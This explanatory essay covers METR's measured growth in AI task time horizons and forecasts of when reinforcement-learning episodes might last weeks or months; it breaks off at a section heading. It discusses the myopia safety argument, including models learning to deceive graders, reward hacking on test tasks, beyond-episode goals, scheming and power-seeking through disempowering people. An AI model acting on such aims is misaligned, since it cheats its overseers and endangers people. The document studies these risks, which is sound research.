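# Measured AI task-horizon growth and when training episodes reach weeks or months

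## The argument from short training episodes

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would work on it, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every few months since 2024. This trend matters for AI safety because one argument that today's models are unlikely to seek power is based on the short tasks they are trained on. Each attempt lasts minutes or hours and is scored at the end, and nothing that happens later affects the training. According to the argument, a model trained this way should come to care about the score and little else. If models take on work that lasts weeks or months, developers may want to train them on attempts of that length, which would weaken the argument. Forecasting when that could happen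 starts with the time-horizon trend and requires several further assumptions, all of them disputable.

### How reinforcement learning trains a coding agent

A large language model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model tries tasks, a grader scores the tries, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of fixing a bug in a software repository. The developer supplies a copy of the repository in which some tests fail, along with an operating system and tools, and the model has to change the code so that the tests pass.

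An agent is a model that acts through tools, working in turns. In each turn, the model writes out some reasoning and issues commands, for instance to open a file, edit it or run a test. Software around the model executes the commands and returns their output, which the model reads before its next turn. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single attempt at a long task can involve hundreds of commands and take hours.

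The attempt ends when the agent submits its code or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens. A program then runs the tests and produces the reward, a single number. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a published recipe for training coding agents, a patch earns 1 if it passes every specified test, including those that passed before the agent changed the code, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt, from its start to its reward. The record of what the agent did and saw during it is called a trajectory, or rollout.

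The reward changes the model by way of a gradient update. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its weights. For any action the model took, the gradient gives the direction in which to nudge each weight so that the same action becomes slightly more probable in the same situation. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), decides which actions to make more probable by comparison. As Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, describe it, the model makes several independent attempts at the same issue, and the method compares their final rewards. If r_i is the reward of attempt i, the standard form of the comparison is

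A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where A_i is the "advantage" of the attempt. The update raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Suppose the agent tries the bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, no attempt did better than the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Liu and colleagues point out that this happens more often as tasks get longer, since one bad patch after hours of correct work brings the reward down to zero.

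The final reward reaches back over the whole attempt. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the return at time t, in the simplest case, as the sum of all rewards from then until the last step of the episode, T:

G_t = R_(t+1) + R_(t+2) + … + R_T

In the coding task, every term except the last is zero, so the return is the same at every step. The choice of which file to open in the first minute gets as much credit as the final edit four hours later. This kind of training strengthens habits that take effort early and are rewarded only at the end. But the sum has no terms after the last step, so if the repaired program crashes a month later, the crash has no effect on the weights. The next episode starts from a new copy of some repository.

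### Myopic training and myopic dispositions

Training is myopic when no reward depends on consequences beyond a short span. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), defines the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning as the reward for the present action plus the expected sum of later rewards, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Fully myopic optimisation sets γ to 0, so only the reward for the present action counts. The training of coding agents is far from fully myopic, because its rewards depend on consequences hours later. The safety argument requires only that training be myopic compared with a plan that takes years, and it is.

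A myopic disposition is a trained model's tendency to give no weight to consequences beyond a short span. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a simple test for it, a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about reward in the current episode should press the button. An agent that doesn't press it may be giving up reward now for more later. The essay treats deceiving the trainers as the same kind of trade, in which the agent behaves well during training to collect reward afterwards. According to the essay, myopic training might produce a myopic disposition but does not guarantee one.

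Gradient updates respond to what a model does in training, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in which the aims cover different lengths of time. Developers train a model to gather as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. A model that wants coins within the ten minutes and a model that wants as many coins as possible for all time could do equally well in that window, in which case the reward would not distinguish them. Carlsmith adds that evolution cannot have selected humans for the effects of their actions a trillion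 years later, yet some humans try to plan on that scale.

These cases show that short training can produce long-term aims, but not how often it does. An advocate of the safety argument can accept all of them and still think a short-term aim is more likely.

### The intended episode and the incentivized episode

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that the bug-fixing example conflates. The intended episode, which he calls the "intuitive episode", is the unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user or one attempt at fixing a bug. The incentivized episode is the span of consequences that actually affects training updates.

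Carlsmith argues that the incentivized episode cannot be longer than the training run. If a run began on January 1, 2023 and finished on July 1, no update could have depended on anything that happened more than six months after the action in question, so the incentivized episode was at most six months long. It may have been much shorter. If the run consisted of four-hour attempts at bugs, with nothing carried over from one attempt to another, the incentivized episode was four hours long. The length of the run also puts a practical limit on training with very long episodes. A developer can run thousands of month-long attempts in parallel, but six months allows only about six rounds in which the model learns from one batch before it starts the next.

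Only consequences that have already occurred count towards the limit. Carlsmith considers a company that rewards a model today for decisions that seem likely to raise long-run profits. Such training could well push the model towards long-term aims, but he does not say that the incentivized episode extends to those profits, because they come after the reward, which depends on a person's prediction of them.

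The two kinds of episode often coincide, because developers tend to give the reward at the end of the unit they have chosen and then reset the environment. The two can also differ. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one, which need not match a single transcript. If a model checks its own finished work for mistakes and receives a separate reward for the check, the check is its own episode. If one score covers work from many transcripts, all of that work belongs to one episode. A developer could therefore limit every transcript to a few hours and still train on a project that lasts weeks. Carlsmith worries that readers will confuse the two concepts and be wrongly reassured by the short one.

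### Rohin Shah's argument

Rohin Shah leads the work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. In a podcast interview published in June 2026 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin asked him why he thinks catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems have goals disastrously different from humanity's, will probably not happen. Shah spoke for himself, not for Google DeepMind.

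A common worry is that training will reward models for fooling graders, because graders make mistakes. Shah agrees that developers could easily train deceptive models by accident, and may even be likely to, but he disagrees about what goals such a model would have. He said developers will not run reinforcement learning over year-long trajectories, and that "a week or a month at most" seemed to him the likely limit. A model would then most naturally learn to use any opportunity, including cheating, to have a high score at the end of the week, which is a very different goal from taking over the world.

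The claim that an AI with short-term aims won't seek power relies on the older idea of convergent instrumental subgoals. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so a capable system with such a goal has a reason to acquire them. A near deadline removes most of that reason. An agent that wants its tests to pass by this evening would gain little from controlling a government, though it might gain a good deal by editing the tests. Redwood Research adds that, for a model that cares only about reward in the current episode, disempowering people is a sensible strategy only if the episode contains enough actions to carry it out or the model can work with copies of itself in other episodes.

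Shah said that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and that he knows of no argument that rules this out. He thinks this outcome is plausible but not what one should expect by default. His argument does give reason to expect ordinary cheating. The argument is one of several reasons for his optimism. He also expects many of the underlying problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them.

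The argument depends heavily on the length of training episodes, for which there are two versions. The "week or a month" in the transcript is a prediction about future training. Wiblin's written summary of the interview uses the present tense: "for now, we're running it over a week at most". The transcript is better evidence of Shah's view, because the sentence in the summary is outside the quotation marks around his words. The two statements are compatible, as training episodes could last up to a week now and reach a month later. A month is a little over four times as long as a week, or about two doublings. If episodes lengthened in step with a time horizon that doubles every few months, they would grow from a week to a month in well under two years.

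Wiblin and Shah recorded the conversation on December 4, 2025, half a year before it came out, so the summary's "for now" and its figure of a week describe training in late 2025 at the latest. Outsiders have little to check that figure against. Toby Ord observed in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the major laboratories do not usually publish how many tokens their training episodes contain.

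### The premises of a forecast

To get from rising time horizons to a weaker safety argument, a forecaster has to accept five premises, in this order:

1. Time horizons keep growing at something like the measured rate. A shortage of computing power or of good training tasks could slow them down.

2. The growth carries over from test tasks to useful work. Tests favour problems that a program can grade, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same unit tests while some are much better engineered than others.

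3. Longer work means longer training episodes. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* expects laboratories to turn to tasks on which feedback takes hours or days. But human task time measures how hard a task is, and agent run time, the time on the clock, can be far shorter. An agent ten times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour working week's task in four hours.

4. Developers have to reward those episodes as wholes. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, already supplement the final test result with credit for progress along the way, and the method of Farquhar and colleagues scores each step by an overseer's judgement of its usefulness, without waiting for the outcome. Cost is a motive for such methods. Ord's article quotes the writer Steve Newman on month-long projects, where a pass-or-fail reward would yield a single bit of information for a month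 of work.

5. Longer rewarded episodes make a myopic disposition less likely, or stretch its span far enough to matter. Carlsmith thinks that episode length does affect the chance of beyond-episode goals, which concern outcomes after the incentivized episode ends. Even so, a model trained on month-long episodes might turn out to be an on-episode reward seeker, which aims at reward within its month and at nothing later.

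Any of these premises can fail while the other four hold, with different effects on the forecast. Slower growth in time horizons would delay the predicted date. If agents work much faster than people, models could, as forecast, be doing projects that take people a month while their training episodes still last a day. If episode length doesn't affect what models aim at, the predicted date could be right but have no bearing on safety. The uncertainties also compound. If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be about 33%.

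A low figure of that kind would not by itself be reassuring, because it covers only the chance that longer episodes undermine the argument. If Shah's concession about generalisation is correct, models could acquire long-term aims from training episodes that never last longer than an afternoon.

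## How a task time horizon is measured

The forecast starts from METR's estimates of the longest tasks that the best models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). They gave the same tasks to skilled people and to AI agents, measured each task's length by how long the people took, and fitted a curve to the agents' successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve reaches a chosen success rate.

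### Choosing tasks and timing people

The first version had 170 automatically scored tasks from three suites. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the agent has to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. METR wrote these tasks to measure old models such as GPT-2, whose time horizon was about two seconds. A suite called HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take from a minute to 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour one, it has to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. The third suite, RE-Bench, consists of seven eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

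METR's human testers are contractors who average about five years of relevant experience. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work quickly. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimates in a later METR note that using ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer overall.

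Only successful attempts count. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa excludes the rest because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. When METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates how long it takes.

Task lengths are based on how long the work takes people new to the project. When METR had contractors fix issues in its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. A four-hour task therefore takes a new hire or freelancer about four hours, but may take someone who knows the code much less.

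### Running the agents and checking for cheating

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, describes how it tests a model. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software around the model, and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. The agent then attempts each test task repeatedly, within limits on time and tokens. Kwa and colleagues ran each task eight times, and METR now runs each one six times.

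METR counts every run as a success or a failure. When a scoring program gives a range of marks, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

An agent can also pass by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. They also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

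### Fitting the curve

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human task time. The numbers h and β describe the agent. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to work with as odds, the number of successes per failure:

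odds of success = (h / t)^β

Suppose an invented agent makes nine attempts at each of four tasks.

| Human task time | Successes | Failures | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 6 | 1/2 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 8 | 1/8 |

Each time the task becomes four times as long, the odds fall to a quarter, so β is 1. The odds pass through 1, an even chance, at two hours, so h is two hours. The horizon at any other success rate follows from

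horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this gives 2 hours × 1/4 = 30 minutes.

Real results never lie exactly on a curve, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Suppose the invented agent had solved the 16-hour task three times instead of once. The best fit would then have an h of about three hours and a β of about 0.67, and the 80% horizon would drop to 23 minutes. The 80% horizon would get worse even though the agent did better, because the extra successes on the long task flatten the whole curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks.

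The effect also occurs in real data. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) rescored all of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. It weights each task in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of four similar tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

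Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon. According to Kwa's note, measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the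 runs had been independent. Extra runs of the same task therefore add little information, and a more precise estimate of the horizon requires more tasks.

### What counts as one task

METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could split them up and finish in an hour. For the same reason, searching ten million words for one sentence is not a long task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

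This rule matters for training episodes because developers can split work made of independent one-hour pieces into one-hour episodes, however much of it there is. They have a reason to reward a long attempt as a whole only when its later steps depend on earlier ones.

The definition becomes less clear for tasks that last months, because every task in the suite is self-contained, while most projects of that length involve other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's method can't settle this because none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a person.

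### Uncertainty near the ceiling

By late 2025, the best models were solving most of the original tasks. In January 2026, METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of those 31, one fewer than before, and used estimates for the rest.

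METR publishes a 95% interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR repeatedly resamples its task families, tasks and runs at random, fits a new curve to each sample, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. On the revised suite, the intervals widened as the models improved.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
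| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Its suite has few tasks longer than 12 hours and none longer than 30, so estimates of long horizons depend more on the assumed shape of the curve. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In March 2026, it also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made all the slopes slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

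Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. For example, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

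Errors of this kind inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. Using one method, METR estimated that correcting for this would lower these models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In a simpler check, METR capped task times at eight hours, which lowered the horizons by 10 to 15%.

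On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The tasks could still show that a model's time horizon exceeded about two working days, but not by how much.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR added new tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some estimated to take people far longer than the old ones and some that are open-ended, on which models do worse.

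Horizons measured on the new tasks are the best starting point for a forecast, but they are not directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Changing the tasks can greatly change the measured horizon of the same model. When METR switched task suites in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

A tenfold increase in human time may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are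 tenfold increases. They found a nearly straight line for tasks above 30 minutes but see no reason to expect it to continue beyond 30 hours. The curve could flatten again, in which case horizons would rise sharply with little real progress, or it could steepen and slow their growth.

### Few long tasks and targeted training

During 2025 the horizons of the best models rose from about one hour to over four. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from the end of that year, criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and many of the tasks in this range are machine-learning exercises or security contests where the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. A company could buy or generate practice problems of the same types, and one or two more successes would noticeably raise its model's horizon. This could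 also happen unintentionally, because companies have commercial reasons to train models for such work.

The essay's example is Claude Sonnet 3.7, which solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours. Its estimated 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed all six tasks that took two to four hours, most of which were security contests.

One of the METR paper's authors agreed in the comments that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons to be careful with the results. To test the suspicion that models have seen the answers, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks, out of 228 in the January suite, that have public solutions. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down.

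Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR noted that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench, and suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. If so, the model did not cheat, but a forecast that starts from 12 hours still depends heavily on five tasks.

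Keeping tasks private does not stop companies from training models on the same types of problem. A model that has practised on thousands of security contests will also do better on a secret one. Kwa concedes much of this point in the note, since any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. A test-maker who wants to avoid overestimating models therefore has to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. Practice gives models a real skill, but it would be a mistake to assume that they have improved as much at work nobody trained them for. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the forecast's second premise, that growth on tests carries over to useful work.

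The essay also suggests that METR's choice of a logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied with a deliberately crude alternative, and the horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter estimated horizons from nearby tasks only, without assuming an overall shape, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The employee attributed the trend to tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length while models' overall scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. This answers the objection to the logistic curve, but it also means that small differences in score become large differences in time. By one commenter's figures, GPT-5 scored 70% overall and Opus 4.5 scored 75%, a difference that corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

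Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR recruited its human testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, had only about three successful times per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also paid bonuses for speed, but one of them went only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin adds that METR's intervals treat the human times as exact, and he expects that intervals for those times would be enormous.

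*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. This widened the intervals around the models' horizons by only 14%, so random error in the human times matters less than Witkin's criticism suggests. Systematic error matters more, because every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if all the times were too long or too short by as much as one tester typically differs from another. Counting the failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas Witkin's complaint about slow testers implies that METR's horizons are too high.

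An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor changes the horizons but not how fast they grow. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

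## Choosing a growth rate and extending it to weeks and months

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the current horizon and the doubling time determine when the horizon will reach a given length.

months to target = doubling time in months × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. An increase from 27 hours to 108 hours is a factor of four, or two doublings, which takes 7.2 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months.

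An error in the current horizon moves every projected date by the same amount. If METR's horizons are all 2.3 times too long, the size of systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, every target is 1.2 doublings further away. That adds about four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about eight if it doubles every 7. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target, so it is small for a horizon of a week and large for a horizon of a year.

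### The candidate doubling times

To estimate the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. METR has since repeated the analysis with other tasks and start years.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original | 207 days (6.8 months) | 166 to 240 days |
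| 2019 to late 2025 | original | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162 to 223 days |
| since 2023 | original | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129 to 211 days |
| since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107 to 161 days |
| since 2024 | original | 109 days (3.6 months) | not given |
| since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days (2.9 months) | not given |

METR rounds the two longest figures to seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models, using new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

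Later start years give faster rates because horizons grew more slowly before 2024 than afterward, and a line fitted to the whole period averages the two rates. Epoch AI found that progress on several other measures of AI ability also sped up, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem in writing before answering. This change in training is a good reason to start the line in 2024.

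A late start leaves few models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had only seven for 2024 and early 2025 and put little confidence in that trend. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. Five months later, METR's doubling time for all models since 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks. With so few points, a couple of new releases or a different way of fitting the line can change the rate considerably.

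A growth rate measured from 2024 also includes some easy doublings. On METR's January tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had one of 60 minutes. In between, the best models crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder. But growth remained fast above that range. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Sonnet 3.7, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

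### How the choice of tasks changes the rate

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the estimates for old models mostly fell and those for new models rose, which made the trend line steeper. For example, GPT-4's November 2023 version and Opus 4.5 came out about 24.6 months apart. On the original tasks, their horizons were 8.5 and 289 minutes, which is 5.1 doublings, or one every 4.8 months. On the January tasks, they were 3.6 and 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

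METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The 2019–2025 rate barely changed, partly because METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

Errors in the human times can also change the rate if they affect short tasks more than long ones. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, and they are especially low for the easiest problems. This makes the weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerates the growth between weaker and stronger models.

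Comparing horizons from the January and November tasks gives slower rates. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to 27 hours a year later would take 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 would give a doubling every eight months. But METR built the November tasks to be harder, so these figures are only weak evidence that growth slowed in 2026.

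For the next year or two, a doubling time of 3.6 months is the best choice. It is the most recent estimate, and it is consistent with the rate since 2024 on the original tasks and with the growth from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5. Seven months is a reasonable slow case because it is the average over six years.

### Dates for a week, a month and a year

Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, because people can't work around the clock. A year is then about 2,000 working hours. The table starts from 27 hours on November 20, 2026, the day METR published that figure.

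| Target horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 3.6 months | At 131 days | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week (40 hours) | 0.57 | January 2027 | January 2027 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| Month (167 hours) | 2.63 | July 2027 | September 2027 | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 6.21 | May 2028 | October 2028 | February 2029 | July 2030 |

Going from a 27-hour horizon to a one-month horizon of 167 hours requires a 6.19-fold increase, or 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about nine and a half months, which leads to early September 2027. The one-week horizon is so close that even the slowest rate delays it by only two months. The one-year horizon requires a 74-fold increase, so the choice of rate moves its date by more than two years.

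These dates assume a 50% chance of success. At 80%, horizons are four to six times shorter, but Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Each target therefore comes two to 2.6 doublings later, which is seven to nine months at the fast rate and 14 to 18 months at the slow one.

METR's trend lines date each model by when its developer announced it, but METR often publishes its measurement weeks later. For example, it added Google's Gemini 3 Pro to its results in February 2026, eleven weeks after the model's release. If the 27-hour model was already a month old on November 20, every date in the table should be a month earlier. The table would then show when developers release such models, and METR's confirmation would come later. Any training episodes that produced the new ability would be earlier still, since developers train a model before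 releasing it.

### How past forecasts have turned out

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their 2019–2025 trend to a one-month horizon, with a central estimate of mid-2029. Their 80% range starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2031 according to the paper's introduction, or mid-2030 according to its summary. The summary's date matches the stated width of about two years. The range does not account for changes in the trend or differences between the tests and real work.

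It is too early to check that date, but the measured horizon is already ahead of the path towards it. If the horizon doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, it should be about seven hours in November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, two doublings more. For the one-month horizon to arrive as late as the start of the range, growth would have to slow immediately to about seven months per doubling. The paper's alternative forecast, based on the faster 2024–2025 trend, put half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, and it now looks much more accurate.

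*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that Cotra, who now works at METR, had made less than two months earlier, in January 2026. The forecast started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours.

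METR then measured Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

So far, the January forecast has done better. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 27 hours on November 20 to about 35 hours by December 31, which is within the January forecast's range. It wouldn't reach 100 hours until June 2027. But the March guess was about tasks like those in METR's old suite, which could not measure a horizon that long. The November tasks are harder, so the guess may have been closer than it looks. Cotra knew how uncertain the Opus 4.6 measurement was but still raised the forecast fourfold, partly because agents had also completed some much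 larger software projects.

An informal poll of METR staff in late 2025, when the longest horizon METR had published was under three hours, also produced good forecasts. On average, respondents gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. The November figure lies between 16 and 32 hours, and at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 32 hours in mid-December. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second. Respondents also gave roughly a 40% chance that there would be no clear answer because there were too few long tasks.

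Some forecasts of sudden acceleration overestimated how fast horizons would grow. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, reached four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

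A related forecast was too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures models without chain of thought, so they must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the research team had given a median forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The team now estimates that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

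Of the forecasts that can be compared with METR's November figure, those that allowed for growth somewhat faster than the 2019–2025 average came closest. None of the comparable forecasts tests how well a trend holds beyond 30 hours.

### Arguments about the shape of the curve

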